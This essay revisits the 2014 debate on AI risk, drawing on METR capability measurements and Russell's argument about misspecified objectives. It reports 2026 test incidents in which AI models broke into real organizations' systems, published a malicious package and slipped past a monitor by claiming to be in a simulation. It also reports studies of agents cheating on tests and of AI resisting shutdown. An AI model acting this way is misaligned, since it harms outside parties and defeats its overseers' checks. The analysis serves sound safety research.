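The skeptics had historical reasons for doubt. British and American funders cut funding for AI research in the 1970s after disappointing results. Another such "AI winter" followed in the late 1980s, after the collapse of the market for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written down by specialists. Lanier gave two examples of the overpromising that causes these winters. Developers promise fully self-driving cars instead of partly self-driving ones, and programs that can hold a full conversation instead of a useful part of one.

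Promises about self-driving cars were premature. Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and it didn't. Waymo, however, began carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week, though only in certain cities. AI has progressed further in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

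Lanier's complaint about premature promises was fair but a poor guide to what happened next. A promise made five years too early can still come true, and no AI winter has followed his talk so far.

### The forecasts of 2014

Lanier also objected to forecasting from acceleration. Some people argued that because our understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, we would soon understand everything. He called this absurd "if you don't know the basic geography which you're traversing". A traveller who is speeding up can't work out an arrival time without knowing the distance. Lanier is right, but his objection applies equally to anyone who is sure that the destination is far away.

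Three days before the talk appeared, Brooks published a post on the blog of his company, Rethink Robotics, that circulated as Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that if we were spectacularly lucky, we would have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. Another of his companies, iRobot, had made the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that he thought might have more volition than any other robot, but a Roomba can't tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of houses.

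His main argument was that computing power doesn't produce understanding. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Faster computers helped, but the researchers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling. He thought AI would need many harder advances of this kind. A malevolent AI would have to understand the world directly, have hands or tools better than ours, and know humans well enough to outwit them. (Russell replied that a system need not be malevolent to be dangerous.)

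Brooks supported his view with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than amateurs, and people tended to predict a date 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes Sotala, who was puzzled that Brooks went from saying nobody knows to telling people to relax. Sotala said that if nobody knows, we shouldn't be too confident in either direction. He was right, because his study is a reason to distrust forecasts of both twenty years and three hundred.

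Two other contributors thought the worry rested on exponential growth. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote of those who feared AI that "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kelly had asked AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in AI's inputs, such as processors and data, but not in its outputs. He wrote in his Technium post that there was no metric of intelligence, and so none that was doubling. He concluded that AI was improving steadily and that we had decades to prepare.

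Kelly concluded more than his evidence supported. If nobody can measure intelligence, nobody can show that it isn't growing exponentially. Even if progress is steady, we have decades only if the remaining work will take that long, and Lanier said we don't know how far we have to go.

Muehlhauser replied to Smolin that neither MIRI nor Bostrom had argued from Moore's law. He said that some parts of AI had advanced quickly and others hadn't, and that most had no good measure of progress, so his own range of dates for human-level AI was very wide. He cited a survey that asked the most-cited living AI scientists when AI would match or beat an ordinary person at most jobs, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Only 29 of the 100 scientists invited answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what the field believed.

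Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than these scientists did. They wanted safety work to start early because it might take several decades. As MIRI later put it, learning that human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe human-level AI were 250 years away. This is a good reply to Smolin and Kelly because it applies to almost any date. But it only works if people can do useful safety research long before they know what the systems will look like, which is harder to be sure of.

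Nothing met the survey's definition by the end of 2024, but this hardly counts against a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. If the median answers are treated as a single forecast, with the probability rising evenly between the dates, then ruling out the first 10% moves the midpoint to where the original forecast reached 55% (10% plus half of the remaining 90%), in the middle of 2052. That alone should have moved the midpoint by only two and a half years, far less than evidence about what AI could do by the end of 2024 should have.

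### Measuring progress in hours

There is now a measure of the kind Kelly couldn't find. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

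*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half whenever *t* equals *h*. If β is 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds on half of five-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take an hour and a quarter. The hours measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works.

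| Year and month | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figure for Mythos Preview. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the November figure, which is based on a new set of tasks. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, roughly tripling each year. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

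Even people who work on these measurements have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half that.

The individual numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge it, and METR had timed people on only 5 of 31 long tasks. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

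Kelly could still say that this does not measure intelligence on a single scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. But the worries of 2014 depended on machines becoming able to do long and difficult work, not on intelligence having a single scale, and on these tasks that ability is growing exponentially.

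### How much carries over to ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidy, and software can usually check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

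Exponential growth closes even gaps this large quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be only 18 months behind. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected, so the delay may be getting longer.

For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude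 Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Brooks has not changed his mind much. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018) he expected a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog by 2048. In a later interview he said that artificial general intelligence could be 300 years away because we may be working with the wrong kind of stuff. He compared this to Newton's alchemy, which was hopeless because turning one element into another takes nuclear reactions, not chemical ones. His caution has proved more accurate about robots than about software. In 2014 he wrote that deep learning doesn't help a machine explain how it knows something or what follows from it. Language models now do both routinely, if not always reliably. Whether a machine has the intentionality of a lizard is harder to check, because nobody has said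 what would count as having it.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer and another contributor to the Edge discussion, has been less definite about dates. In 2025 he told an audience at a GeekWire event that human-level AI was still three to five "miracles" away, including the ability to form a new abstract concept and reason about it. He said the miracles could happen tomorrow or take another ten years. He also said that a small group at OpenAI and Microsoft had believed "a crazy proposition", that spending billions of dollars on computing would be enough. The spending produced far more than Brooks had led people to expect, though researchers also needed new designs. Myhrvold still dismissed AI overlords as like Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. But people's fondness for imaginary villains is not evidence of how soon his miracles will happen or what would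 follow.

The argument from acceleration has returned in a new form, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

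In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. Lanier's objection applies directly to this extrapolation, and Cotra partly concedes the point by calling it naive. METR has measured the speed, but nobody knows how far away superintelligence is or whether progress will stall on the way. If it does stall, a likely place is work that calls for judgment, such as choosing which research to pursue, because success there is slow to confirm and developers have less to train on.

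## Whether a capable machine would do harm without malice

Pinker and Kelly both doubted that a machine would have any reason to turn on people. In a comment that MIRI quotes, Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species, and a superhumanly intelligent robot needn't want to take over the world.

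Kelly, writing on The Technium, treated the matter as an engineering problem. He argued that if AIs make decisions that are socially, legally or commercially unacceptable, people will change the algorithms. He found it hard to imagine an AI preventing this. Engineers, he said, have no use for a program that nobody can alter, and he couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable when it could just as easily let anyone edit it. But a few sentences later he suggested that AIs might have a reason to do so, since evolution seems to have made human minds hard to reprogram and AIs "may need the same self-protection".

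Kelly also misread Lanier by counting him among those who had "raised an alarm about AI". Lanier was alarmed by what belief in the myth does to people, and he thought the fear of a takeover was silly.

Another contributor, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, was more worried about machines that are not intelligent enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, gave the example of a program that has learned from millions of small consumer loans. The program may approve such loans better than people do, but it will probably fail on a few thousand complicated business loans, and nobody can say whether one that works in Britain will work in Brazil. Their immediate concern was that people would give machines "decisions that they don't have the intelligence to make". That kind of harm should become rarer as machines improve, but Russell described another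 kind that could get worse.

### Russell's reply

Late in the discussion, Russell replied to Brooks, who had put malevolent AI centuries away. In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, he argued that the idea that makes something possible can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible. The comment opens with the physicist Leo Szilard, who demonstrated uranium fission in March 1939 and went home with little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the great authority on radioactivity, had called the hope of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

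The Szilard story is a good reason not to treat an expert's dismissal as proof. It is weaker evidence about how fast a technology can arrive, because getting from Szilard's idea to a working reactor took another nine years. It is also a single case chosen with hindsight, and as Pinker later pointed out, experts have also wrongly predicted nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. Russell didn't claim that the story proved anything about AI. He thought that worry required only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That is a low bar, but he wasn't asking for much. He considered regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected, and wanted AI researchers to change what they were aiming at.

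He complained that many contributors had answered bad arguments, such as crude appeals to Moore's law or the idea that consciousness and evil intent would emerge spontaneously, and had ignored better ones from Bostrom and from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about the drives that advanced AIs would tend to share. This is a fair criticism of Pinker's comment. In the contributors' defence, the bad arguments were the ones appearing in newspapers, and Lanier was answering those.

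Russell's own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means the expected score of the outcome on a utility function that people have presumably supplied. His premises are that the utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

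### The variable that nobody mentioned

Russell observed that when a system chooses the values of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

For example, a machine divides 100 units of water between a factory, which turns each unit into one unit of output *a*, and a river, which keeps *r*. The operators tell it to maximize *a*, so it leaves the river dry. But what people actually value is

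*V* = *a* + 10√*r*, with *a* + *r* = 100

Giving the river one more unit reduces output by one unit and adds about 5/√*r* to the river's value. The loss and the gain are equal when *r* is 25, so that is the best choice.

| Output *a* | River *r* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 120.7 |
| 75 | 25 | 125 |
| 90 | 10 | 121.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

A machine that started from an even split and could raise output only to 75 would have made people better off at every step, so its operators would have had no reason to doubt the objective. A more capable machine with the same objective would go on to empty the river.

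The effect doesn't always occur. If the factory can use only 60 units, the machine gains nothing by taking the other 40, and *V* is about 123. A rule that the river must keep at least 25 units gives the best result. Including the river in the objective also works, even if the operators misjudge its importance slightly. If they use 8√*r* instead of 10√*r*, the machine leaves 16 units and *V* is 124. If they use only √*r*, it leaves a quarter of a unit and *V* is below 105.

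So a machine does not need a perfect account of human values to do well in this example, and even leaving out the river loses only a fifth of the possible value. But if a town drinks from the river, leaving it out could lose all of the value. Russell's warning of an "irreversible impact on humanity" applies only if the machine omits a variable that important and is powerful enough to push it to an extreme.

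Pinker (2015) did address this argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He thought that an AI could pursue one goal at the expense of human safety only if it arrived faster than people could design precautions. He argued that engineers had used common sense to make table saws and food processors safe, and that AI was progressing slowly enough for "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This is a better reply than the one about alpha males. It works when people can see the harm early and undo it, as when a river's level falls, but less well when the early results are all encouraging.

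### Why a machine might resist correction

Muehlhauser, replying for MIRI, was glad that Pinker separated intelligence from goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. This isn't reassuring, though, because intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it any more than bad ones. Muehlhauser imagined an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi. More computers would help it, and people who might build a rival AI would be in its way, even if it didn't dislike them. He thought resources and self-improvement would help with almost any goal an AI could have, which makes them instrumental goals, sought because they help achieve another goal.

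Muehlhauser also answered Kelly's question about what an AI would gain by becoming unalterable. Suppose the machine expects to calculate a trillion digits if left alone, but its operators plan to switch it to weather forecasting. Judged by its current goal, the switch would be a disaster, so preventing it is worth some effort. He made an exception for a machine that trusts someone else to modify it better than it could modify itself.

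On this argument, the machine has a reason to resist, but it won't necessarily do so. To resist, it must also know about the change, plan far enough ahead for the change to matter, and have some way of preventing it. If resistance would probably fail and lead to a shutdown, the machine would produce more digits by cooperating, at least until the odds improved.

### Must it maximize, and whose values?

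These arguments are strongest for a machine that maximizes something. A machine told to produce 60 units of output and then stop has no reason to empty the river. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that even a machine with a limited target could never be certain it had succeeded, and might use enormous resources to check. A machine that maximizes its chance of having succeeded would do this, but one that stops when it is 99% sure would not.

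Today's language models don't clearly maximize anything. Training a model to earn high scores doesn't necessarily make it pursue high scores in every situation. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but many people use contraception.

Russell's other premise compares the machine's objective with "the values of the human race", as if there were one set. Kelly expected most of the friction over AI to arise because people disagree about what is appropriate. Suppose a farmer values the river at 6√*r* and an angler at 14√*r*, where *r* is the number of units left in it. The farmer would leave 9 units and the angler 49, and a machine could not determine by research which of them is right. But both would rather have 25 units in the river than none. People with quite different values can agree to reject the extreme outcomes that worried Russell, though they still need politics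 to choose among the rest.

### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. They said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run included about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

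The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To publish malicious code under that name, the model needed an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, and eventually found a free email service. Fifteen outside machines, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

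This is the pattern Russell described, on a small scale. The model had no grudge against the security company, and it sought money only to help with the task. It also had some knowledge of human values. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

Stupidity, in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense, doesn't explain this well. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of cases. Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45%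 of the time either way. Telling the model bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from taking that route to the upload, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do it.

The model's persistence doesn't look much like the steady pursuit of a fixed goal. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time after three more turns of the model's own work. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The effect is still dangerous, but Muehlhauser's argument about resisting correction depends on a lasting goal.

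In one of the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was a legitimate target because it shared a name with the fictional one. In another, an unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realized that it wasn't, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore good evidence of harm without malice but very little evidence about takeover. Nobody stepped in to stop or change the models during the runs, so the situation Kelly and Muehlhauser disagreed about did not arise. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

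Kelly was partly right about reprogramming. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training explains some of the improvement. It had left certain training tasks out of the final Mythos 5 because it worried that they made the model lazy. These included tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

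But people can only correct what they notice. Anthropic's first search missed one of the break-ins, which happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, later tested on the Mythos 5 run, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed.

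### How cheating spreads among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a milder offence under much better controls. Vaid fixed the designs of the 17 experiments in advance and used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work.

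| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments, but Vaid also ran tests that changed one thing at a time. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The cheat seems to have spread partly because agents took acceptance as permission and partly because the record contained working code. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when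 the honest agents stayed silent.

As in the water example, the measured goal (passing the test) took priority over what people wanted. But the instructions here stated the rule explicitly, and most agents followed it when they worked alone. If these agents had a fixed utility function that favoured cheating, one label in a file would hardly have made so much difference.

The habit did not persist very well either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

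Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Vaid's results show a serious problem for anyone who runs teams of agents, because testing each agent alone would miss most of the cheating. They are not evidence that the agents want power or would resist being switched off.

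### Provable alignment

In 2014 Russell proposed replacing the pursuit of pure intelligence with the pursuit of intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He thought value alignment should be as much a part of AI as containment is of fusion research. In his answer to Edge's 2015 question to its contributors, he suggested that machines learn values by watching people. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. It should begin with a wide range of guesses about what people want, avoid risks, and talk to them at length before doing anything serious. Russell admitted that people's behaviour is a poor guide to their values because they are inconsistent and weak-willed. For example, a smoker who buys cigarettes may badly want to quit.

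Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) turned this into a design. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and treats human behaviour as the main evidence. The uncertainty is meant to solve the problem of the pi machine. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had worked out how in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). If the machine first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner knows which case it is, the owner will prevent the bad outcome. The average is then 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

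Owners make mistakes, however. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below 40%. If the machine is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should defer only to an owner who is wrong less than 5% of the time. A more confident machine has less reason to defer, and its confidence may be misplaced. When Anthropic's researchers paused Mythos 5's run and asked how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. They asked why it was going ahead anyway, and it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

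The proof holds only if the machine's model of people is roughly right. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine of this type can ignore a shutdown command if its designers got that model wrong. Developers have adopted part of Russell's idea, since they commonly train language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. Russell wanted such judgments treated as uncertain evidence about the objective, but developers usually treat the resulting scores as the objective itself, which brings back the problem of the forgotten river.

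*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Russell and many others, set out a more general programme. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world, an exact specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check that the AI meets the specification. Nobody has done this for the values of a large language model. AI's new ability to prove theorems will help with the proofs, but nobody has yet stated "does not harm other people" exactly enough to be proved.

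Engineers can state narrower requirements exactly, such as that a test machine must have no route to the internet. Meeting that requirement would have taken no theory of human values, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four break-ins. But Anthropic also wants its models to behave well when such barriers fail, and it calls making extremely powerful models do so reliably "an unsolved technical challenge".
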